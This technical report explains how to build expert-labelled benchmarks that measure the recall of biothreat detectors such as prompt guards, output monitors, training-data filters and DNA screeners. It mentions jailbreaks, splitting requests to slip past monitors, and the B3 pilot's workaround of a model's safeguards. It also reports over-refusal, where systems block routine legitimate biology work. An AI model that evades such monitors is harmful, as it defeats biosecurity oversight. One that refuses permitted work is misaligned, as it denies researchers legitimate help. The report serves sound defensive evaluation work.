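# Biothreat recall benchmarks with expert labels: how to build them, keep them independent and report recall at a fixed threshold

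## What a biothreat recall benchmark measures

A biothreat recall benchmark is a test set for systems that look for signs of biological misuse. It consists of prompts, documents or genetic sequences, each labelled by biologists or biosecurity specialists as a threat or benign. The system checks the items without seeing the labels, and its recall is the share of the threats that it flags.

Companies that offer large language models run biothreat detectors on what users ask and what the models write, because a capable model might help someone make or spread a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order run detectors on incoming orders. Both want to catch threats while avoiding false alarms, since most people who ask about viruses or order a gene have a legitimate reason. Recall measures the share of threats caught and doesn't count false alarms. The same detector can have a recall of 60% or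 93% on the same items, depending on the score at which it raises a flag.

(The word also has an everyday sense, a model reproducing facts from memory. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a benchmark of refusals, use it that way when they describe question-answering tests. Recall in the statistical sense has nothing to do with memory.)

### Four kinds of detector

In this report, a detector is any system that scores an item for biological threat. Four kinds are relevant, and the first difference between them is what counts as an item.

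A prompt guard screens a user's prompt before it reaches the language model, so each benchmark item is one prompt. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) introduces a small guard called *BioSafe-Guard*. An encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a linear layer turns that list into a risk score. The guard refuses any prompt that scores above 0.5 and passes the rest to the model unchanged.

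An output monitor reads what the model writes, often together with the request, so each benchmark item is a response or a whole exchange. OpenAI described such a monitor in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model). A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the response to a category in a threat taxonomy, if one applies. The system scans user messages and tool calls as well as final answers, so it also serves partly as a prompt guard.

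Measured recall depends on the choice of item. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (July 2026), OpenAI reported biology recall of 87.7% for prompts, 89.7% for the model's generations and 94.8% overall. OpenAI does not explain why the overall figure is higher, but it is probably because the system can catch an exchange by flagging either the prompt or the generation.

A training-document filter runs before the model is trained. Each item is one document from the training corpus, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold so that the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to filter text on dual-use biology.

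A sequence screener checks DNA or protein sequences instead of text, so each benchmark item is a sequence, typically one that a customer has ordered. *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes the usual routine: the provider runs a similarity search against curated lists of pathogen and toxin sequences, sends flagged orders to a human reviewer, and sometimes asks the customer for further attestation.

Depending on the case, a false alarm can be a refused question, a blocked answer, a missing document or a delayed order. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for a document filter might be far too high for a chatbot.

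### Scores, thresholds and the four counts

Most detectors give each item a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every item with a score at or above it. Comparing the flags with the expert labels gives four counts: threats flagged (true positives, TP), threats missed (false negatives, FN), benign items flagged (false positives, FP) and benign items let through (true negatives, TN).

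Take an invented benchmark with 200 threats and 800 benign items, and an invented detector tried at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats flagged (TP) | 120 | 186 |
| Threats missed (FN) | 80 | 14 |
| Benign items flagged (FP) | 4 | 16 |
| Benign items let through (TN) | 796 | 784 |
| Recall = TP / (TP + FN) | 60% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% | 2% |
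| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 96.8% | 92.1% |

An operating point is a threshold together with the recall and false-alarm rate it produces. The table shows two operating points of a single detector, with no retraining between them.

Recall uses only the threats, and the false-alarm rate uses only the benign items. Doubling the number of benign items of the same kind would leave both roughly where they are. Precision, the share of flagged items that are threats, draws on both groups and therefore depends on prevalence, the share of threats among all items. Writing p for prevalence,

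precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)).

Prevalence in the invented benchmark is 20%, far higher than any operator should expect in ordinary traffic. Suppose one item in 1,000 is a threat and the detector screens a million items. At threshold 0.05 it flags 930 threats and 19,980 benign items, so precision falls from 92.1% on the benchmark to about 4.4%. At threshold 0.5 it flags 600 threats and 4,995 benign items, a precision of about 10.7%. The detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same as before, but reviewers now spend nearly all their time on benign items.

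Two further terms describe the scores themselves. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with a tie counting as half. It involves no threshold:

AUC = P(score of a threat > score of a benign item) + ½ P(the two scores are equal).

The invented benchmark contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one threat and one benign item. The table shows that each of the 120 threats at or above 0.5 scores higher than the 796 benign items below 0.5, and each of the 66 threats between the two thresholds scores higher than the 784 benign items below 0.05. The threat therefore scores higher in at least 147,264 pairs, so the AUC is at least 0.92 whatever the individual scores are. A detector can rank threats above benign items very well and still miss 40% of the threats at a threshold of 0.5.

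A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the items are threats. At the stated prevalence, for example, about 80% of the items it scores at about 0.8 should be threats. The invented detector is badly calibrated. Of the 78 items it scores between 0.05 and 0.5, 66 are threats, so its scores are much too low, which is why its recall at a threshold of 0.5 looks so poor.

Some detectors, such as reasoning models that return only a category, produce no score to adjust. Such a model has a single operating point unless its developer changes the instructions or retrains it.

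### Knowing, refusing and flagging

Published safety reports contain several similar-looking percentages about biology that measure different things. Some measure how much dangerous biological knowledge the model has, others how often it refuses to share that knowledge, and others how often a detector flags such content.

Capability tests measure a model's knowledge. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics that are close to hazardous knowledge but harmless in themselves. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, is harder and more practical. Its questions are about laboratory problems, and expert virologists average 22.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored 55.5% when OpenAI tested it on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio.

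People who test a model's capabilities try to keep safeguards from affecting the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested that model with the production classifiers switched off and excluded refused questions from the reported virology scores. These scores would therefore be the same even if a detector failed completely.

Refusal tests measure how a model itself responds to requests. BioTIER, for instance, contains prompts that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. These figures cover only the model, and OpenAI evaluates the monitor separately.

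The GPT-5.6 system card reports all three measurements. Sol scored 55.5% on virology troubleshooting and gave a response that was not unsafe to 94.3% of severe prompts, while the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology threats in its own evaluation set. The last two numbers are nearly equal by coincidence, and one can change without the other. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on severe prompts (94.3% against 95.8%), while OpenAI found the reasoning monitor's performance comparable.

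Multiplying the two miss rates, 5.7% and 5.2%, gives about 0.3%, but that is the share of threats that get past both layers only if the layers face the same items and fail independently. OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but neither percentage measures how far it succeeded. A cleverly disguised request, for example, might well get past both layers.

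Refusals are hard to separate from detections when a general-purpose language model serves as the detector. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening the work of AI agents that design genetic sequences, reports a test on 482 toxin records and 362 benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 399 of the toxin records. Of the other 83, it flagged 2 and allowed 81.

A model's recall can depend on how the benchmark counts refusals. One model flagged 2 of 482 toxins and refused to engage with another 399. Its recall is 83% (401 of 482) if a refusal counts as a flag, 0.4% if it counts as a miss, and 2.4% (2 of 83) if refusals are left out. The 83% is hard to take seriously as detection, because the model also refused 136 of the 362 benign records, which would make its false-alarm rate 38%. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every record and allowed all 482 toxins, so its recall is zero under all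 three rules. *BioFirewall* reports refusals in a separate column, which seems the right choice because readers can then apply whichever rule matches what the surrounding system does when it gets no verdict.

### What recall leaves out

A detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall means little without a false-alarm rate from the same threshold and the same run. OpenAI published recall for the GPT-5.6 monitor without a false-alarm rate. A year earlier, it had published a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor, on examples that biology experts had labelled by hand. At those rates, for every 100 threats in the set, the monitor flagged about 84, along with about 46 benign items. OpenAI said that it had optimised for recall and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. The false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from recall and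 precision alone, because it also depends on how many benign items the set contained.

The recall figures in the two cards, 83.8% for ChatGPT agent and 94.8% for GPT-5.6, come from different test sets. Recall varies with the test set even when the detector is unchanged, so the higher figure doesn't show that monitoring improved. OpenAI filled the ChatGPT agent set with hard cases, including jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The GPT-5.6 set mixed borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples.

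The class of item the detector has to find matters as much. The same ChatGPT agent card gives a recall of 96.0% for the fast classifier in the first tier. That figure measures how well the classifier identifies biology among other subjects, using machine-made labels. Most biology is harmless, so this is not a measure of biothreat recall.

Recall also doesn't measure how well a detector catches kinds of threat that the benchmark lacks, and it barely reflects kinds that are rare in it. Suppose that 180 of the 200 invented threats are of a familiar kind and 20 are of an unfamiliar one. The 186 that the detector flags at threshold 0.05 could be all 180 familiar threats and 6 unfamiliar ones. Overall recall would still be 93%, though recall on the unfamiliar kind would be 30%. Removing the 20 unfamiliar threats from the benchmark would raise recall to 100%, with no change in the detector.

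Sequence screening has this problem. *CRC-Screen* notes that similarity search can miss very short fragments and AI-designed protein variants that keep their function but differ in sequence from known examples. A benchmark of full-length, well-known sequences would not reveal either weakness.

Recall gives every missed threat the same weight, whether the item would have saved an attacker months of work or repeated a textbook, and is not designed to measure how much harm a miss could cause. Evidence from capability tests does not settle that question either. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a low score on such tests is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because the tests leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related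 laboratory protocols with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from the models, but many participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow, which weakened the test, and there were signs of help on individual subtasks. The trial therefore does not show that a missed item is harmless.

Harm also depends on whether a detector's misses are independent or clustered. OpenAI worries less about a single response that slips through than about repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which it thinks an attacker would need. Suppose someone sends ten threatening requests to a detector with 93% recall. If the misses are independent, the odds are about even that at least one request gets through, and about one in 350 billion that all ten do. But if the misses cluster around one way of disguising a request, an attacker who finds that disguise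 can use it all ten times, even though the detector's recall on the benchmark is the same.

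## Defining the threat class and writing the items

A recall figure covers only the threats in the benchmark, so the work starts with deciding what counts as a threat. Three recent projects made that decision in different ways. SecureBio's BioTIER, published in July 2026, has 542 prompts that experts sorted by how dangerous a full answer would be. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 107 research tasks, some of which hide a hazard in the attached data. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, from the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, derives prompts from the steps an attacker would have to take. It produced the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3, December 2025), which has 1,010 prompts.

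BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal measure refusals, and B3 measures uplift, which is how much more a model helps an attacker than ordinary search tools would. None of them was designed to measure a detector's recall, but building them involved most of the choices that a recall benchmark requires.

### The threat model

A threat model is a description of who might attack, what skills and resources they have, and what they want to do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, gives the example of a small group with about $15,000 that wants to make one of the most tightly regulated agents. Its members have at most an undergraduate science degree, and the assumed obstacle is specialised laboratory technique.

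That last detail affects which questions count as threats. If the group is limited by poor technique, a beginner's troubleshooting question belongs among the threats, while a question that only an experienced virologist could act on might not. For a state weapons programme, it would be roughly the other way round.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue that earlier benchmarks concentrated on sophisticated attackers. They think low-skill attackers are more likely to attempt an attack and would gain more from a model's help. They admit that including these attackers makes labelling harder, because a low-skill attacker may ask exactly what a curious student asks. A detector that reads only the text can't flag one person's request and pass the same request from another, so a label has to record whether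 the operator wants that text blocked, whoever sends it.

As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who writes these benchmarks has planned a biological attack, so benchmark writers have to reason from past cases. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity-relevant tasks, recommends drawing on historical attempts and on capabilities that new technology might bring. A benchmark based only on past attempts would leave out anything that has only recently become possible.

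### The taxonomy

SecureBio sorted its prompts by severity, into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (CA) has 249 prompts on a narrow range of the most dangerous topics. A model should refuse them for everyone, apart from specially vetted safety testers.
- Biomedical DURC (BD) has 149 prompts. DURC stands for dual-use research of concern. A model should refuse these for the general public but could answer them for verified researchers.
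- Related Biology (RB) has 144 harmless prompts, which a model should always answer.

BioTIER has no single correct recall because of its BD set. Suppose a detector flags 235 CA prompts, 65 BD prompts and 6 RB prompts. These flag counts are invented, but the set sizes are real.

| | Service for the public | Service for verified researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat items | CA and BD (398) | CA only (249) |
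| Benign items | RB only (144) | BD and RB (293) |
| Recall | 75.4% | 94.4% |
| False-alarm rate | 4.2% | 24.2% |

Both columns use the same detector, threshold and prompts. Changing only the definition of a threat shifted recall by 19 points.

Ackerman and colleagues organised B3 by the stages of an attack. Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft outline, which became 9 categories and 27 narrower elements, running from the decision to pursue a weapon through acquisition and production to avoiding discovery. The same experts then listed 117 tasks that an attack would require or that would make it more likely to succeed. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask along the way. The team included non-specialists to get the kind of questions an untrained attacker would ask. The researchers then removed duplicates, questions that were easy to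 answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

The second stage turned questions into prompts. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidates by generating prompts online, asking people to play the attacker and searching existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, kept the prompts that could reveal uplift and ran quality checks, which left 1,010 prompts.

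Starting from the attack helps because it brings in steps that aren't biology, such as choosing a target or avoiding attention. These steps are a good test for a two-stage monitor like ChatGPT agent's, because the first stage checks for biology and a prompt about logistics might never reach the second.

The taxonomy also determines how much each kind of threat counts. Acquisition and production account for 547 of the 1,361 questions behind B3 (40%), while the category for enhancing an attack's effects accounts for only 30. The themes within BioTIER's CA and BD sets contain from 5 to 32 prompts each. A single miss on a 5-prompt theme lowers recall by 20 points, so recall on small themes is very noisy. But averaging across themes can hide a real gap. Marshall and colleagues found one CA theme in which most of the models they tested answered every prompt. Even for the four models with the highest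 refusal rates, that theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts they answered.

### The unit of labelling

BioTIER labels single prompts, while BioSecBench-Refusal labels each task together with its files. In one published BioSecBench-Refusal example, the prompt is an ordinary-sounding request to produce a protein, but the attached file contains the sequence of a toxin. A prompt guard that sees only the message has nothing to flag. If the benchmark counts this as a miss, its recall figure partly measures whether the guard had access to the file. That may be the right measure for a whole system, but it is of little use for judging the guard.

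Labels for an output monitor have to describe the response or the exchange. If the model refuses a dangerous prompt, the exchange is harmless, so BioTIER's prompt labels would be wrong for many of the transcripts its prompts produce.

The B3 pilot gives an idea of how far prompt labels and response labels can diverge. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran the prompts through an open-source model. They worked around its safeguards to get as many answers as possible, but it still refused 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept them, and danger to the public if they became available.

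Every prompt came from the attack outline, but most of the answers weren't very dangerous. The experts rated 17.8% of them at 6 or above on the 10-point danger scale, and 5.0% at 8 or above. Even with these ratings, someone still has to choose the score at which an answer counts as a threat. An output-monitor benchmark built from these answers would contain about 168 threats with a cut-off of 6 and about 47 with a cut-off of 8.

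Some threats are apparent only when a session is considered as a whole. One test in *BioFirewall* covers attacks that a user splits into smaller requests, and it uses whole benign sessions as controls. Labelling each request separately would be a mistake for these attacks, because every request might be harmless on its own.

### Writing the threat items

Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote all of BioTIER's prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The specialists varied the prompts' length, tone and directness, and how expert the sender seems. In some, they left out or disguised the type of organism so that a detector can't rely on its name. SecureBio then had language models rate each prompt for detail, creativity, skill and practicality, looked for gaps, and asked the specialists to fill them.

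BioSecBench-Refusal, built by 14 specialists, hides the hazard more thoroughly. Its 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional projects that avoid obvious warning words, and the danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses or compares the attached data.

Templates make it easier to produce many items, but those items cover fewer distinct threats than their number suggests. *BioFirewall* reports a rewording test that combines four underlying hazards with a fixed set of templates. It rightly gives no confidence interval, on the grounds that the results aren't a sample of real attacks. Testing a hundred wordings of one hazard shows whether a detector copes with rewording, but very little about whether it would detect a different hazard.

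For B3, Ackerman and colleagues kept only prompts that a person using ordinary search tools couldn't easily answer. This makes sense for measuring uplift, but it excludes easy questions that make the sender's purpose plain. An operator may well want to flag those questions, and a detector's recall on B3 would not measure how well it catches them.

A question that fits in the attack outline isn't necessarily worth blocking. One of the sample questions that Ackerman and colleagues published is about the difference between two standard measures of dose, which is in any textbook. A detector that sensibly let such questions through would score worse on a benchmark that labelled them as threats.

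BioTIER excludes jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and languages other than English, so a recall figure from it applies only to plain, single-turn requests in English.

### Benign items close to the boundary

A keyword filter can get a respectable recall without understanding the prompts. Of the 398 threat prompts in BioTIER, 174 concern select agents, the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most closely. A filter that flagged exactly those prompts would have a recall of about 44% and almost no false positives on questions about cell biology or protein chemistry. A longer list of alarming words would raise recall further. To expose such a filter, the benchmark needs benign items that contain the same names and words.

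The excellent result for the guard in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* is hard to interpret. The guard flagged 624 of 631 toxin-design prompts and only 3 of 300 benign requests to design ordinary proteins, with an AUC of 0.998. All seven missed prompts concerned proteins that a database lists as toxins but that researchers also study for legitimate purposes, and none used words such as "venom" or "neurotoxin". The paper interprets these misses as a sign of where the boundary between dangerous and benign design lies, but a guard that had only learned to recognize such words would probably miss the same seven. Including benign prompts that use the same vocabulary, such as requests related to antivenom research, would help distinguish the two explanations.

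The 61 "Routine" tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are benign items of this sort. The specialists adapted them from published research, and many mention pathogens or toxins openly. One is a request for peptides that bind to a snake toxin, which is the kind of work that leads to antivenoms.

Wintermute and colleagues ran all 107 tasks three times on each of 16 configurations (a model plus the software that lets it act as an agent). In the direct version, the agent simply receives the task. The run counts as a refusal if the provider's safety filter blocks it or the model declines. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks.

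If a refusal counts as a flag, those systems have a higher false-alarm rate than recall, which is worse than flagging tasks at random. Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the systems react to surface wording, citing a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates across configurations. I don't think the correlation is strong evidence by itself, because it would also appear if some providers were stricter about everything, and the 16 configurations include several models twice. The higher refusal rate on Routine tasks is more convincing, since those tasks contained more obvious warning words but were less dangerous.

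In a second version of the test, the agent judges the task instead of doing it. On a Red-Team task, it must answer "refuse" and name at least one risk that a human reviewer had assigned. On a Routine task, it must accept and report no risks. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of Red-Team tasks this way, against 13% in the direct version. The improvement is tentative, because the filters blocked so many runs that few real judgements remained. Asking for a reason is still worth copying where a detector can give one, because it shows whether the detector recognised the hazard or refused for something unrelated.

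BioTIER's benign (RB) set shows how boundary items can reveal refusals that other harmless prompts miss. Ten of its 24 themes are boundary themes, which contain 60 harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of weapons programmes or how biosafety levels work. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the RB set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, so it refused about 34 prompts, and its refusals clustered in the boundary themes. If all 34 were there, it refused more than half of the boundary prompts, and a test without them would have shown no refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such refusals as errors of judgement at the edge of risk rather than a blanket refusal to discuss biology.

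The RB set has two weaknesses as a test for detectors. Its prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the threat prompts, so a detector could do fairly well by flagging long, practical requests. And with 60 boundary prompts, a single false alarm gives a rate of 1.7%, so the set is too coarse for an operator who needs to keep false alarms well below 1%. A better design would pair each threat with a benign item on the same organism that has similar length and technical detail but lacks the dangerous part. Writing such pairs is slow and takes expertise, but I can't see another way to rule out such shortcuts.

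Labeling an item "benign" is still a policy decision. Wintermute and colleagues warn that their Routine tasks are comparable to work published in journals, but not perfectly safe. An operator with a stricter policy could reasonably refuse some of them. Benchmark builders should settle the policy before anyone sees the detector's results, because otherwise they may be tempted to relabel each false alarm as a borderline threat.

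Computer-generated benign items need to be tested with several random seeds, because the false-alarm rate can depend on the seed. *BioFirewall* reported no false alarms on randomly generated control sessions at the seed it had specified in advance. When it tried 20 seeds, one of the system's checks flagged 1 of 60 sessions at 12 of those seeds. The difference is small, but it changes the false-alarm rate from 0% to usually 0% or 1.7%.

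### Metadata

Each BioTIER prompt comes with its risk set and theme, the kind of organism or toxin involved, the specific agent and its taxonomic family, whether it is a select agent, and an estimate of the sender's skill. Developers can use these fields to check whether a detector does worse on toxins than on viruses, for example, or misses more prompts from experts than from beginners.

Benign items need the same fields as threat items. BioTIER's select-agent tag applies only to CA and BD prompts, so a user who wants to compare threat and benign prompts about the same organism has to match them by the agent's name.

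BioSecBench-Refusal has tags for biosafety level, type of agent, type of request and technical field. The biosafety tags made it possible to see that the gap between Routine and Red-Team refusals grew as the level rose from 1 to 3, which suggests that over-refusal most affects legitimate work on more dangerous organisms. In B3, every prompt can be traced to a question, a task and a stage of the attack, so a developer can find the stage at which a detector fails.

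A recall benchmark should also record who wrote each item, when, and from what source or template. Without these details, it is hard to check whether the items overlap with training data.

### From refusal and uplift to recall

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, running each prompt ten times. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's system blocked it. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates on the 398 threat prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among models with openly available weights, GPT-oss 120B had the highest rate, at 47.1%.

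These percentages combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's filter, so they don't measure the filter's recall alone. The mixture can also change without notice. When the team repeated the May test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from Google's filter, compared with none in May. Gemini's July figure is therefore probably close to the filter's recall on this set, at a threshold that only Google knows.

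To measure a detector properly, the tester has to send the items directly to it and keep each item's raw score. Each benchmark also needs its own changes.

| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Refusal | Refusal, and recognition of hidden hazards | Uplift |
| Threat items | 398 prompts | 46 tasks with files | 1,010 prompts |
| Benign items | 144 prompts | 61 tasks | None |
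| Changes needed for recall | Decide whether BD counts as a threat; add benign prompts that match the threats in length and detail | Give the detector the files; decide which Routine tasks the operator would allow | Relabel prompts by whether to block them; add benign prompts |

B3 needs the most work because its labels reflect uplift, which isn't what a detector has to identify. The pilot doesn't fully measure uplift either, since experts rated the model's answers but nobody tried to carry out the tasks with and without its help. The experts found the answers mostly accurate (7.3 out of 10 on average) but often incomplete (4.8). Only 10.0% of answers scored at least 6 on all three of accuracy, completeness and danger.

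Trials with human participants measure uplift more directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also gives results on BioTIER, describes a small trial in which novices worked on a plan with help from one of two models, and a specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators. The developer concluded that neither model gave material uplift, but the evidence for that is weak because the sample was small and had a significant outlier. Such a trial doesn't test a detector, but its transcripts could be valuable for building a recall benchmark because they contain what novices actually type when they try to get dangerous help, while most benchmark prompts are experts' guesses at what novices would type.

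### Publishing or withholding the items

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders check it more thoroughly, by disputing labels, looking for duplicates and noticing shortcuts that its authors missed. But the published items may help an attacker, and developers may train on them.

How much an item would help an attacker depends on its type. A prompt is mostly a request for information, but a document for testing a training-data filter, or a sequence for testing a DNA screener, may itself be the hazardous material. A collection of items can also be more dangerous than any one of them. Ackerman and colleagues published B3's categories and elements but withheld the ordered list of 117 tasks because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They also withheld the name of the pilot model because it had refused so little. Marshall and colleagues don't identify the theme that nearly every model failed,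 since an attacker could use it to choose what to ask.

Training on the benchmark is a greater worry for detectors than for language models. Ackerman and colleagues argue that developers can't train models on B3 because the correct answers aren't available online. That doesn't prevent training a detector on B3, because developers train detectors on prompts and labels, and they already know that the label on a B3 prompt is "threat". SecureBio withholds some BioTIER prompts so that it can check for this kind of leak.

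One compromise is to use harmless proxy items, like the WMDP-Bio questions, but results on proxies may differ from results on the real items. Ackerman and colleagues argue that the public literature on a notorious pathogen differs from the literature on a harmless relative, so how well a model answers questions about one is a poor guide to how well it answers questions about the other. The problem is more direct for detectors. If a detector relies on the names of dangerous organisms, swapping in harmless names lowers its measured recall. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample disclosure that a benchmark leaves out pathogens with a history as weapons, and anyone who uses proxies should make a similar statement.

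One version of B3 has a placeholder wherever an organism would be named, and the tester fills in the names. This makes the prompts safer to circulate, but testers who fill in different names are running different benchmarks, so they need to report which names they used.

Gated access keeps the items intact and limits who can see them. SecureBio gives BioTIER to developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request, and publishes the taxonomy, a few example prompts and a tracker of models' scores. Wintermute and colleagues released one Routine task and one Red-Team task and restricted the other 105. Those two examples explain the design but are too few for readers to check the labels. Summary statistics can provide some of the missing information. For example, readers without access can learn from the BioTIER paper that the benign prompts are shorter than the threats.

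The benign items are harmless, but if the benchmark's owner publishes them all, a developer could train a detector to pass exactly those items, making its false-alarm rate look lower than it is. Publishing a sample and keeping the rest private avoids this. Alternatively, the owner can run the detector and return only the counts for each theme, so the developer never sees the items. The developer then has to give an outsider access to the detector and its scores, which is sensitive for a commercial safeguard.

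## Obtaining expert labels and estimating their errors

Benchmark builders use the phrase "expert labels" for at least five different practices. In some of them no expert ever read the individual item.

- An expert writes an item to be a threat, as with BioTIER's dangerous prompts and the hidden hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal.
- Experts judge an item that already exists, such as a user's message or a model's answer. Biology experts did this for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent monitor.
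- An item inherits its label from a collection that experts put together.
- A database keyword supplies the label, so that a protein counts as a threat because the database lists it as a toxin.
- A language model assigns the label and experts check some of the results.

Each labeling practice has its own typical error. An expert who writes a threat knows what the sender is supposed to want, but a second expert who sees only the text may find nothing worth blocking. A database keyword describes a protein and isn't enough to determine whether a particular request about it is dangerous, as with the seven prompts that the guard in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* missed.

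Judging existing items avoids both problems but takes a lot of time. For *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of misuse questions across 12 sciences, three PhD candidates rated each of 173 model answers. Each answer took 1.47 hours to annotate and 0.62 hours to review in each of two rounds, or about 470 hours for the whole set.

Li and colleagues had three language models vote on a severity level from 1 to 5 for each of the 2,400 dangerous questions. Human experts saw only ties and refusals, so they would not have seen a mistake that all three models shared. The three models are also among the 31 systems that the benchmark tests.

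### Inherited labels in *Deep Ignorance*

The test set for the *Deep Ignorance* training-data filter mixes several kinds of label. It starts from two collections of PubMed papers that accompany the WMDP-Bio questions. The "Forget" set has 24,453 papers containing the kind of proxy knowledge that the questions test, including the papers used to write the questions. The "Retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology. The names come from unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget the first set and keep what it learned from the second.

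O'Brien and colleagues call these labels "gold" because of their comparatively high quality, and in a blog post about the study they describe the Forget papers as expert-labelled. But a paper gets its label from belonging to a collection. The label means that the paper is relevant to a WMDP topic, which isn't quite the same as a biologist deciding that a filter should remove it.

The benign labels have a different weakness. The Retain set excludes papers on the topics of the biosecurity questions, which were filtered out with unpublished keywords. It therefore probably contains few harmless papers with alarming vocabulary, the kind most likely to cause false alarms. Some of the other benign documents are probably very easy to classify. The training, validation and test splits contain 74,016 gold benign documents, 7,656 more than the whole Retain set. The extra ones presumably come from collections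 on cybersecurity, physics, law and other subjects that O'Brien and colleagues added as benign examples.

Nearly all the gold documents are scientific papers, but a training corpus also contains news, lectures and exam questions. To add variety, O'Brien and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite every proxy paper and some general papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web documents. The resulting test set contains 30,330 documents.

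| Source of the label | Proxy (threat) | Non-proxy (benign) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-curated collections ("gold") | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten documents | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

Only 23% of the threats are original papers with a gold label, while 68% are rewritten versions. A rewritten version keeps the label of its source even if the small model that rewrote it left out the detail that made the paper relevant. If a paper's label is wrong, the error usually appears four times, once for the paper and once for each of its three rewritten versions.

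### Why the blocklist's recall stayed at 98%

The first stage of the filter is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidate terms from the gold threat papers in the training split and confirmed that each was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if threat papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences. Documents containing two or more terms go to a trained classifier with a low threshold of 0.0105.

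On the gold and rewritten documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. When O'Brien and colleagues added the Llama-labelled web documents, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%.

Llama labelled only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so every threat among them counted as a hit and every benign document as a false alarm. The second recall figure is therefore not evidence that the blocklist also works on web text. The published percentages confirm this. The first pair of recall and precision figures implies about 9,588 flagged threats and 6,864 flagged benign documents. Adding all 1,027 web threats and all 6,637 benign web documents gives a recall of 98.21% and a precision of 44.02%, which exactly match the second pair.

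The drop in precision therefore comes from adding a batch of documents that were mostly known false alarms, and recall could only go up. Neither figure measures how many threats on the web the blocklist misses, because that depends on documents nobody labelled.

The blocklist's recall on web text could fall within a wide range. The blocklist passed about 375 million of roughly 410 million pretraining documents (91.58%). Llama labelled 11.4% of its sample of flagged documents as threats, which would mean about 3.9 million flagged threats if the sample is representative. Recall would be about 91% if 1 in 1,000 of the passed documents were also a threat, and about 51% if 1 in 100 were. Experts could narrow this range by labelling a random sample of several thousand passed documents.

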